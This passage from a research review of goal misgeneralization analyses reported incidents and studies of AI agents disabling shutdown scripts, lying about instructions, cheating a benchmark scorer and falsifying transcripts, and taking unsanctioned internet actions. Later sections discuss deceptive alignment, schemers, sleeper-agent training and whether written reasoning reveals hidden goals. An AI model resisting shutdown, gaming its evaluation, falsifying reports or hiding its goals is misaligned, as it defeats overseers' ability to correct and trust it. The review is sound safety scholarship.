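Much of this evidence comes from chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an action. A chain of thought can leave out what influenced the action. But the agents' open discussion of cheating in the Hugging Face case is fairly credible, because they generally seemed to think the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning, even as they tried to falsify the rest of their transcripts.

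Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, but this is much weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, their searches could have missed stronger cases. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. That model was itself involved in the attack, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked results, although those the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

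Explanations a model gives afterwards deserve less trust. OpenAI doesn't show users its models' full reasoning, so the Palisade team had to ask the models why they had disabled the shutdown script. Many said they needed to finish the task. One claimed the developer had told it to override the shutdown, when its instructions were the opposite.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. In the DeepMind experiment, Gemini sometimes questioned in its reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It did so in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply at once without an advance instruction to accept shutdown, and in 89% of such runs with one. Because Gemini failed to comply much less often when given the instruction, these percentages correspond to about 307 and 142 of the 1,000 runs in each condition. Such suspicions may have caused much of the non-compliance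 that remained after the instruction was added. OpenAI likewise says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

### An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026). The targets were in practice real people and organisations, but the agents failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

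Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that all 19 actions came from 10 of the attempts. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts alone don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such behaviour, because the two models may have made different numbers of attempts and one long attempt can contain several actions.

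An unclear instruction is a more plausible explanation here than at Hugging Face. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and, according to Out-Law, hadn't explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there. An agent could reasonably use the internet for the challenge, but only an odd reading of the task would permit attacks on uninvolved people. An agent might also have made the simple error of mistaking a real organisation for part of the exercise.

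Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI also saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". Deception would be evidence against an innocent misunderstanding if the agent knew it was dealing with real people, but if it thought they were characters in the exercise, deceiving them might have seemed part of the challenge. Specification gaming and a misgeneralized goal of completing the challenge by any means both remain possible explanations.

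### Records that could settle the cases

After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own investigation had left out how training produced the behaviour. The table suggests what to look for in each case.

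| Case | Useful record or experiment | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown | Rewards from training tasks with time limits, interruptions or blocked tools | Reward for getting round them would point to gaming, and reward for stopping to a misgeneralized goal |
| Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol | Its training scorers' verdicts on the same tricks | Acceptance would point to gaming, and consistent rejection would count against it |
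| The agents' message board | The earliest improvised messages in training, and the rewards before and after them | Messages that began before any reward for them would support misgeneralization from the official tool |
| The attack on Hugging Face | The same test with one added sentence limiting the permitted targets | A large drop would show that wording matters, and a survey could then show whether the original was unclear |
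| AISI's test | Full transcripts, attempts per model and a repeat with explicit limits | These could separate an unclear instruction from a mistaken belief about the targets |

For the message board, a developer could also retrain a model with the official collaboration tool but remove every episode that rewarded improvised communication. If the new model still used unofficial channels, reward for that behaviour couldn't be the whole explanation. This experiment would be expensive, but it would test the cause more directly than searching the agents' reasoning again.

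The records need to include training from before the developer tried to correct the behaviour. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to avoid detection. A later model that no longer mentions the scorer may have a better goal or may have stopped writing down its reasons.

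## How representative the documented cases are

Training records could show what caused a known case of goal misgeneralization, but not how common such cases are. Estimating that would also require knowing how researchers found the known cases and how many systems generalized correctly without anyone writing about it.

The table lists the main cases. "Designed" means researchers chose training data or a prompt consistent with two goals. "Test designed" means they took an existing kind of system and designed only the test to tell the goals apart. "Found" means researchers came across the failure in work with a different aim.

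| Case | Origin | Runs or seeds | What changed at test | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Designed | Several seeds, 10 in DeepMind's version | Position of the coin | Shallow heuristic of moving right |
| Corner maze | Designed | Several seeds | Position of the cheese | Several goals that depend on the layout |
| Yellow-line maze | Designed | Several seeds, 100 in the repeat | Colour and shape of the object | Agent detects the line through one colour channel |
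| Keys and Chests | Designed | Several seeds | Ratio of keys to chests | Outdated estimate of a key's value |
| Monster Gridworld | Designed | 10 seeds per episode length | Longer episodes, with no monsters left | Outdated estimate of the danger |
| Tree Gridworld | Designed | One run plotted, others similar | Number of trees, through the agent's own felling | Agent was still learning |
| Gopher's needless questions | Designed | One model, 100 prompts per number of unknowns | Number of unknowns | Shallow heuristic that the first reply is a question |
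| Agreeable maths assistant | Designed | At least five training runs | User's answer is wrong | Model can't judge the answer before the working |
| Robot policies on LIBERO | Test designed | Three models, 2,500 trials each | Instruction | Missing skill for the new tasks |
| Resistance to shutdown | Test designed | 100 initial runs of o3 | Notice of a shutdown | Unclear instructions |
| Agent that follows its partner | Found | One trained agent | Order in which the partner visits the spheres | Agent can't explore alone |
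| InstructGPT on shoplifting | Found | One model | Harmful request | Labelers preferred helpful answers |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Found | One incident, about 1,200 agents | Benchmark with many unsolved tasks | Training rewarded similar cheating |

Researchers designed eight of the 13 cases from the start. Of the three found cases, InstructGPT and the Hugging Face attack may well be specification gaming. The agent that follows its partner is therefore the only found case in which the training feedback was clearly correct.

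### How researchers chose their examples

Langosco and colleagues set out to show different kinds of goal misgeneralization. Their agents learned to pursue a direction (CoinRun), a place (the corner maze), one of two visual features (the yellow line) and a step toward the reward (collecting keys). Showing one example of each kind is a sensible way to survey a new problem, but the number of examples depends on how many kinds the researchers thought of and doesn't measure how often each occurs.

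Shah and colleagues acknowledge in their longer paper that they built many of their examples to fail, so these are weak evidence of how likely the failure is. Rohin Shah has since described from memory how much work the examples took, and warned that some details were probably wrong.

- **Monster Gridworld** needed quite a lot of tuning. The team knew from the beginning what result it wanted. In one early version, the agent ran around to avoid the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, it moved almost at random, perhaps because apples and shields were packed so densely that planning a route hardly paid.
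- **Tree Gridworld** originally had shields too. The agent typically didn't even learn to collect them, and the team spent a long time on this before it removed them. The simpler version worked after a little more tuning.
- **Gopher's needless questions** appeared as soon as the team tried the idea.
- **The agent that follows its partner and InstructGPT** took no coaxing at all.

Most of this tuning served to make the agent competent, which almost any reinforcement learning project has to do, so it weakens the evidence less than it may seem to. Making the monsters faster is an exception, because it removed a way for the agent to stay safe without shields and so pushed it towards the proxy.

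The team also tried many ideas that it never published. In one, it expected a language model that summarized news articles to learn that stating real-world facts is important, and then to make up facts when it summarized essays that contained none. Shah recalls that the model did sometimes invent facts, but that its behaviour was too strange overall to count as competent pursuit of a wrong goal. As this example suggests, the discarded attempts weren't necessarily cases of correct generalization. Nobody has published the number of such attempts, so we can't work out a success rate even for deliberate efforts to cause the failure. Shah agreed with a reader that competent misgeneralization wasn't the default in most unusual situations for the systems of 2022.

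Researchers also choose which runs to show. Shah and colleagues randomly chose all the clips they posted of the agent that follows its partner, unlike the main CoinRun and Monster Gridworld clips. This case therefore involves the least selection of any in their collection, both in how it was discovered and in which clips they posted, but it covers only one agent.

### What gets onto a public list

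Shah and colleagues at DeepMind keep a public spreadsheet of examples and invite anyone who has come across goal misgeneralization in AI research to submit a case. Each entry therefore depends on someone noticing a failure, knowing the term and reporting it.

Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, built an older list of specification gaming examples in a similar way, by merging several scattered lists and adding a form for new submissions. *Specification gaming examples in AI* limits the list to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". That rule is reasonable for a teaching resource, but it favours striking cases over mild ones. Neither list records the systems that behaved as intended, so counting entries can't show how often either kind of failure occurs.

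The count also depends on who classifies the failures. In *AGI safety course workbook*, Shah and Krakovna ask students to classify failures as specification gaming, goal misgeneralization or capability misgeneralization, or to answer "it depends" when there isn't enough information. One exercise is a version of the InstructGPT case in which a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, and "it depends" seems the right answer. If many real failures also lack the information needed to classify them, two careful people could get quite different totals from the same incidents.

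Some cases never reach a list because they are mentioned only in passing in work about something else. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by following text or video instructions. When shown a video of someone punching a cow, the agent may run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch it. The paper relates this to goal misgeneralization and lists such overgeneralizing among the agent's most common mistakes, but gives no figure. It also notes that the behavior is useful when the requested thing isn't available, so punching another animal is a failure only if a cow was within reach.

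The same paper reports that the tendency became weaker with more training data. When asked to look up and punch a tree for a wooden log, a version of the agent trained on less data often looked up and punched the air, while a version trained on more data walked to a tree first. This failure is closer to a lack of skill than to a wrong goal, since punching the air achieves nothing. We can't tell from it whether more data would also stop the agent from punching the wrong animal.

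### Missing successes and missing failures

Published cases overstate how often goal misgeneralization happens, because few people would write a paper about a robot that correctly follows a new instruction, as everyone expected. Most of the successes in the literature come from studies of failure. One example is the DeepMind agents that learned to collect the coin anywhere.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found the evidence for goal misgeneralization weak. All its examples were demonstrations rather than failures of deployed systems, some with crude differences between training and test, and it found no real-world harm. Krakovna, whom the review quotes, also considered the evidence for goal misgeneralization weaker than the evidence for specification gaming. Agents have since caused harm at Hugging Face, outside a test, but this doesn't overturn the review's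 conclusion because specification gaming explains so much of the case.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. The review argues that in practice a wrong goal often shows up as poor performance. A classifier that has learned to look for rulers will do badly at finding malignant tumours in more varied photographs, and nobody is likely to deploy it. This is reassuring about harm, but it also means developers may correct or abandon many affected systems without asking whether they had learned the wrong goal or lacked skill. A count of deployed systems would miss these cases.

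Researchers also use different names for the same failure. The review treats a study of software that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays as an example of goal misgeneralization, while the study's title uses the word "shortcuts". Much of the work on robot policies likewise uses the terms shortcut learning or causal confusion. Users of a commercial assistant might describe a misgeneralized goal as bias, excessive caution or reward hacking, and the company might never check which description was right. Some failures probably also look like success, since a proxy goal does no visible damage until it leads to different behavior than the intended goal would.

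It isn't possible to say which of these biases is larger. The shortage of published successes matters most for game agents, where researchers went looking for failures. For deployed systems, unnoticed and mislabelled failures could matter more, but no one has estimated how many there are.

### What the numbers of runs allow

A large number of runs can look like a way round these problems. Only one of the 512 maze agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained on a white line was a capable gem-seeker, a rate of about 0.2%. The ends of the exact 95% interval for this rate are the solutions of

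$$(1-p_{\text{low}})^{512} = 0.975$$

$$(1-p_{\text{high}})^{512} + 512\,p_{\text{high}}\,(1-p_{\text{high}})^{511} = 0.025$$

The first equation gives the lower limit, the rate at which one or more such agents would appear in only 2.5% of repeats of the experiment. The second gives the upper limit, the rate at which at most one would appear in 2.5% of repeats. The interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.08%, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower.

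The 0.2% figure is the rate of one odd preference that the researchers singled out after looking at the results, not a rate of goal misgeneralization. Their appendix lists ten unusual agents among the 512, including one with slightly circular preferences (cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, purple over cyan) that they attribute to chance. Ten in 512 is 2%, with an interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.6%. In their first experiment, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line. If the designers wanted lines, that is a failure rate above 50%. Figures from this one simple maze therefore range from 0.2% to more than 50%, depending on what one counts.

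A clean record also proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 tests without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be 3%. After 500, it could still be 0.6%, which would mean 6,000 failures a day for a system that handles a million requests a day. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

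The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, and repeated tests of one trained agent usually aren't. Suppose researchers train $k$ agents, test each on $m$ episodes, and find a correlation of $\rho$ between the outcomes of two episodes played by the same agent. The results are then worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. Take 10 agents with 1,000 episodes each, the numbers in DeepMind's CoinRun study. If $\rho$ were 0, they would amount to 10,000 tests. At 0.5, they amount to 20. At 1, when each agent always does the same thing, they amount to 10, however many episodes it plays.

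Ten agents can still be informative if they all behave the same way. If all ten ran past the coin, the true failure rate for that exact set-up would very probably be above 74%, because a lower rate would produce ten failures out of ten less than 5% of the time. In the Hugging Face attack, however, most of the agents shared one model and they influenced each other, so the 700 that joined are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones.

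### Why the rates don't transfer

Each of these intervals describes one training set-up, with a fixed game, network, data set and test. More seeds make the estimate for that set-up more precise but provide no information about a different one. Results can differ greatly between set-ups. For example, the share of varied levels needed to correct the agent was very different in CoinRun and the corner maze.

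The overall rate that people usually have in mind is an average over set-ups:

$$P = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

Here $p_s$ is the failure rate in set-up $s$, and $w_s$ is the share of real systems that resemble it. Suppose there were only two kinds of set-up, one that fails 90% of the time and one that fails 1%. If the first kind made up 5% of real systems, the overall rate would be 5.5%. If it made up half, the rate would be 45.5%. The designed experiments show that some values of $p_s$ are high, but they provide no evidence about $w_s$ because the researchers chose set-ups for their high $p_s$.

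### A study that would give a rate

Shah and colleagues would like to see research on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice, and their longer paper proposes a way to do it. Researchers would take trained systems, vary features that had stayed fixed in training, and count how often the systems pursued a wrong goal. A version that avoids the selection problems above might go as follows:

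1. Draw the training set-ups from a list that nobody compiled with goal misgeneralization in mind, such as all the environments in several standard benchmarks.
2. For each one, list the features that never change in training but could change in use. In CoinRun, these would include the coin's position, the agent's starting side and the direction of gravity.
3. Pick features and new values at random, and write down the intended behaviour before running anything.
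4. Train several seeds per set-up and test them all on the changed version.
5. Have people who don't know the hypothesis sort each result into correct behaviour, lost skill, a wrong goal or unclear.

The CoinRun experiment by Langosco and colleagues measured the rate of lost skill (dying or getting stuck) on levels like those in training, but measured the rate of goal misgeneralization on levels with the coin moved. The two rates therefore don't give a breakdown of outcomes when the coin is moved. For that, a study should measure every outcome on the same levels.

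The sample would have to be fairly large. If the true rate were about 10%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points would take

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.03^2} \approx 384$$

independent combinations of set-up and feature. At 40 minutes of training each, as in the simplified maze, that is about 256 hours on one graphics processor. At 30 hours each, as in CoinRun, it is about 11,500 hours, before any extra seeds. That is affordable for a large laboratory, though not for models that take months to train.

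Writing the list of features would be harder than paying for the computation. Almost everything about a game is fixed in some respect, and most changes, such as a new shade of sky, would probably have no effect. The overall rate would therefore fall as more trivial features were added to a list of suspicious ones. Reporting the rate separately for each type of feature would be more useful than publishing one overall number.

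Several studies come partway to systematic sampling. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* comes closest, because it measures behaviour while widely varying the share of levels where the goals call for different behaviour. However, it varies only one feature per game, which the researchers chose because they expected it to mislead the agent. Brown and Young tested every pair of their objects, but they were predicting preferences and had no intended goal to count failures against. Chen and colleagues sorted robot runs by behaviour, which is the right kind of count, but they also chose which changes to test.

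Researchers tested an agent that follows its partner by varying the partner's speed, the noise in its movements, the order of its visits and the agent's view. Goal misgeneralization occurred only when the partner made its visits in the wrong order. Four hand-picked changes aren't enough to estimate how often it occurs in general, but this mix of outcomes is probably closer to what a systematic study would find than the published collections are.

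Results from supervised learning, where researchers have studied shortcuts for longer, suggest that underspecification is widespread, which makes it less likely that the game agents are exceptions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite D'Amour and colleagues (2022), who retrained models in several fields with different seeds and got equal scores on ordinary tests but different behaviour on unfamiliar data. They also cite a similar finding for larger language models. These results don't provide a base rate for goal misgeneralization, because a model can behave differently on unfamiliar data by making more errors, without following any other rule well.

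## What the cases predict for more capable systems

Writers on AI risk use the documented cases to support four predictions about more capable systems:

1. Goal misgeneralization will persist as systems improve.
2. The wrong goals will tend to be simple, often rewarded or useful for many purposes.
3. A more competent system will do more harm with a wrong goal.
4. A sufficiently capable system may hide a wrong goal during training.

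The predictions need separate tests because some could be true and others false. For example, goal misgeneralization could become rarer but do more damage each time it happened.

### Scale and misleading cues

Training always leaves some features of the world unchanged. Shah and colleagues give the absence of a major world war as an example. A system can learn a goal that works only while such a feature holds. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann accept that a wider range of training tasks would remove many misleading correlations, but they expect some to remain.

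A language model's training text covers wars, droughts and pandemics, while a CoinRun agent has seen only CoinRun levels. One objection is therefore that broad pretraining already supplies the missing variety, and Shah and colleagues themselves list larger models and more data among the things that often make systems more robust. But reading about a pandemic doesn't give a model feedback on how to behave in one, and the feedback it does get still comes from a much narrower set of situations than the text covers.

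Shah and colleagues called for research on how goal misgeneralization changes with scale. Most of the evidence so far concerns a closely related problem, reliance on spurious cues, which predict the right answer in training only by coincidence.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same example answers. All three picked up accidental patterns, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, though these are habits of style rather than goals. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the paper reports no obvious trend with size.

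*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tests reward models that judge answers about images and can take the shortcut of relying on only one kind of input. The largest of three models was the most accurate overall, but all three did poorly on some unfamiliar data. A training method designed to counter the shortcut raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4 points for the 2-billion-parameter model, 6.8 for the 4-billion and 10.4 for the 8-billion, so the largest model had the most unused ability. If a company trained an assistant with a reward model that took this shortcut, the resulting failure would be specification gaming.

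*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), a study of smaller models, helps to explain when extra capacity is useful. It examines a collection of real and fake news in which no publisher had articles of both kinds, so a model could recognize the publisher's style instead of judging the content. A pretrained transformer ranked articles from familiar sources almost perfectly. But it had learned the shortcut more exactly than a smaller linear model, and it lost 2.5 times as much average precision (a measure of ranking quality) when style stopped being a guide.

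In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), the training data for some tiny transformers included examples that contradicted the shortcut. When the shortcut was common, one-layer models still relied on it after 15,000 passes through the data. They were right on 90% to 100% of the examples that fit the shortcut, but only 1% to 20% of those that contradicted it. Two-layer models could learn the correct rule with enough training, though not in every run.

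The paper attributes this to what happens once a model has mastered the shortcut. In ordinary training on labels, an example pushes on the weights roughly in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Suppose that 98% of examples fit the shortcut and have $p = 0.999$, while 2% contradict it and have $p = 0.01$. The total push from each group is then

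$$0.98 \times 0.001 = 0.00098 \qquad\quad 0.02 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$$

In this invented case, the rare examples have about 20 times as much influence on training as all the others combined, so a model with enough capacity can learn the correct rule. If the data contain no such examples, nothing in training discourages the shortcut, however large the model is. We should therefore expect larger systems to drop wrong goals that their training contradicts even occasionally, but to keep some that it never contradicts.

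Recent large models still rely on spurious cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best often followed them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns missing from those examples, which supports the case for varied training data, but it lowered overall performance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models link sentence structure to subject matter, and that people can exploit this to bypass refusals. It did not test models that reason before answering.

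More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models on predicting grades from data that included irrelevant features. DeepSeek R1 and all the Claude models tested did worse when they reasoned for longer, while Qwen3-32B improved. A few solved examples in the prompt removed the problem in every model. The models evidently could make better predictions but focused on the wrong features when they had no examples.

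### Which proxies to expect

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simple or frequently rewarded. This fits the results from Keys and Chests, and also from CoinRun, where "move right" seems simpler than recognizing a coin.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 blog post, offers an explanation for the preference for simplicity. Suppose that a network has $n$ weights and that a goal requires particular values for $k$ of them, leaving the other $n - k$ free to vary. With three weights, a goal that fixes one has a whole surface of solutions, while a goal that fixes two has only a line. Training should therefore be more likely to find the goal that fixes fewer weights. The post presents this as a guess and does not test it. A commenter suggested that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. Tree Gridworld also fits that suggestion,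 since the agent learned to fell trees quickly before it learned restraint.

It is hard to predict what will be simple for a network to represent. Few people would have guessed that maze agents would detect a yellow line through one arbitrary colour channel. Simplicity can also favour the intended goal. Ngo and colleagues point out that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English", which would fit InstructGPT's success in other languages.

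Ngo and colleagues argue that a system is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They predict that training might reinforce a goal of acquiring money, tools or other resources, because many real tasks require them. They also predict that training might reinforce a goal such as "maximize the recorded reward", which correlates with reward on every task, even when the reward is correct.

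The evidence for the first prediction is thin, consisting mainly of the agent that collects too many keys and the analogy with human evolution. The second prediction has more support because agents in the 2026 incidents seemed preoccupied with their scorer, although this preoccupation may have arisen because cheating was rewarded.

### Competence and harm

Ngo and colleagues explain the link between competence and harm with an agent that plans. It has one learned model that predicts what its actions will lead to and another, $\hat{r}$, that predicts reward. It chooses the actions with the highest expected total:

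$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_H}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat{r}(s_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state after step $t$ and the expectation comes from the first model. Better predictions of what actions lead to should reduce capability failures. But if $\hat{r}$ is wrong, they also help the agent reach the wrong states. If reaching a bad state costs 10 and better predictions raise the agent's success rate from 30% to 90%, the expected loss rises from 3 to 9. A real, though simpler, example is the agent whose skill let it follow a misleading partner from one penalty to the next.

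Shah and colleagues extend the argument with a hypothetical coding system. Programmers reward it for useful changes to software, and it learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts a change. At first, writing good code is the best way to get those clicks. Later, the system becomes capable enough to copy itself onto other computers, steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

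In the story, the system pursues its goal extremely persistently and has no other motives. A real system might also learn honesty, which would limit what it did to get merges. Ngo and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt it would be enough. A system that wants money and has learned a slightly inaccurate idea of honesty could search for strategies that meet its own standard but not ours, and it would find more of them if it searched better.

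Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a hypothetical hospital system that generates many possible plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that with more search, the system would find plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room and never operating, rather than start blackmailing people to prevent lawsuits. This is a good reason to doubt that more optimization always produces a clever strategist. However, the hospital's patients would still go untreated, and the example is weak evidence about a system that can check whether its plans work in the real world.

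There is also some evidence that larger models fail less consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the part that repeats across attempts, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. It measures incoherence by the share that comes from variance:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

In one experiment, models learned to imitate the steps of an optimizer. On longer sequences, larger models had much less bias than smaller ones but only somewhat less variance, so their remaining errors looked less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when both bias and variance fall. For example, if squared bias falls from 40 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%. The experiment should make us less confident that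 a capable system's mistakes will be purposeful. But a misgeneralized goal causes no bias on tasks where it leads to the same behavior as the intended goal, so low bias on familiar tasks can't rule it out.

### Knowing what people want

A more capable system will probably understand its designers' intentions better, but Ngo and colleagues argue that it can know the intended goal without pursuing it. The system doesn't choose its goal. The training algorithm selects weights that score well and suit its inductive biases, which may favour another goal even if the network also accurately represents what people want.

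Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant that schedules Alice's social life. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, she usually met friends in restaurants, so the assistant learned the goal of booking restaurants rather than arranging whatever she preferred. When she asks for a video call during the pandemic, it understands the request but tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID. Its knowledge of what she likes makes it more persuasive.

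The hypothetical shows that the combination is coherent but doesn't show that it is likely. Real systems show milder gaps between what they know and what they do. For example, language models that could recognize an ambiguous question usually answered it without asking what it meant.

Training can select the goal of doing what people want only if the network can represent what people want. The CoinRun agent couldn't, so its behavior doesn't show how often training would select that goal in a system that can. Large language models can represent what people want, which should make the intended goal easier for them to learn.

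Better understanding also makes other goals easier to learn, including telling evaluators what they want to hear. Ngo and colleagues cite experiments in which small language models often ignored false labels in their prompts, while larger ones picked up the pattern of false labels and produced more falsehoods. Whether better understanding helps therefore depends on which of these goals the feedback favours.

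### Goals that stay hidden

Shah and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems that are knowledgeable and intelligent. The first does its task as intended. The second has a different goal but does the task too, because it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The two behave identically in training, so even a perfect reward would score them the same. Ngo and colleagues call the second kind of behaviour deceptive alignment. They say such a system would seek high reward because this makes people more likely to deploy it and training less likely to change its goal.

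The second reason matters only to a system that cares about the fairly distant future. Suppose that misbehaving now gains the system 1 unit of what it wants, after which training removes the goal. If it instead behaves well for the remaining $T$ steps of training, it can gain 1 unit at every later step. With a discount factor $\gamma$, waiting is worth

$$\gamma^T + \gamma^{T+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

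| Discount factor | Training steps left | Value of misbehaving now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 1 | 74 |

Only the systems in the last two rows would hide their goal. The first two would reveal theirs during training, which can correct it. The numbers are invented and based on the assumption that the system knows when training will end and that nobody will stop it afterwards. A system less certain of either would have less reason to wait.

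None of the game agents could have reasoned this way, but language models have some of the necessary abilities. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, a 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about its own nature and training. It was also right every time when judging whether a news article could have been in its pretraining data. However, it made these judgements because the researchers asked it to, and it showed no sign of using them to protect a goal.

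Ngo and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly after a certain date. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This is good evidence that a hidden goal could persist once a system had it, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce such a goal.

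### The counting argument

A long report by Joe Carlsmith tries to estimate how likely training is to produce "schemers", systems that seek high reward as a means to some long-term goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, whereas other systems need a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. There are therefore more possible schemers, and without other information we should expect training to produce one.

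Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the examples is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000 - 992} \approx 10^{430{,}096{,}561}$$

Almost all functions that fit the training pairs fail on the other pairs, yet the network generalized. Networks can represent the functions that fail. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids these solutions even though they are nearby.

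The parody shows that having many possible goals doesn't by itself make a bad one likely. *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post from May 2026, makes a related point using a random chord of a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks its endpoints, its distance from the center or its midpoint at random. A count of goals likewise depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

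Commenters on both posts defend a weighted version of the argument. Simpler functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights, so a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. Some commenters think friendly goals would get a tiny share under almost any reasonable weighting. The May 2026 post's author replies with an analogy. Very few possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs. We would need to know what training selects for, which the count doesn't measure.

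One commenter used CoinRun to argue against the counting argument. With 2% of the coins in random places, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless strange rules also fit the training set. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that such an agent is far from capable of scheming. If a system can scheme, any goal it might have fits every training example, because the best way to achieve that goal is to give the right answer for now. Varied levels therefore can't rule out a schemer, although they do rule out "run right".

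This reply also weakens the parody. Developers can notice and discard a network that memorizes its examples, because it fails on new ones, whereas a schemer would pass that test. But Byrnes's reply assumes a system that already plans and deceives well, and he grants that deception takes extra computation, which counts somewhat against it.

Belrose and Pope put the probability of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which seems much too confident. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't establish that scheming is rare. They also give reasons to think scheming is unlikely, but only briefly. One is that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. The dispute matters less for ordinary goal misgeneralization,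 because experiments have already shown that training sometimes selects a wrong goal.

### Whether written reasoning would reveal a hidden goal

A system that plans to hide its goal may have to write some of the plan down. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tested how much 25 language models depend on their written steps. The models tracked the contents of boxes through a series of swaps. Xin replaced one step in a model's reasoning with a wrong but possible state of the boxes, then checked whether the rest of the reasoning and the answer followed the change.

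Larger models followed it more. The rank correlation between size and reliance on it was 0.80 among the capable models, on problems they had solved before the change. Without written steps, no model with up to 14 billion parameters did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

This is mildly reassuring about long plans, but much larger models may reason more without writing it down. A goal also takes far fewer steps to represent than a plan. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which the correct answer in every example given to a model was "A". The model then chose "A" even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that never mentioned the pattern. Written reasoning may therefore show how a system plans to do something complicated without showing why.
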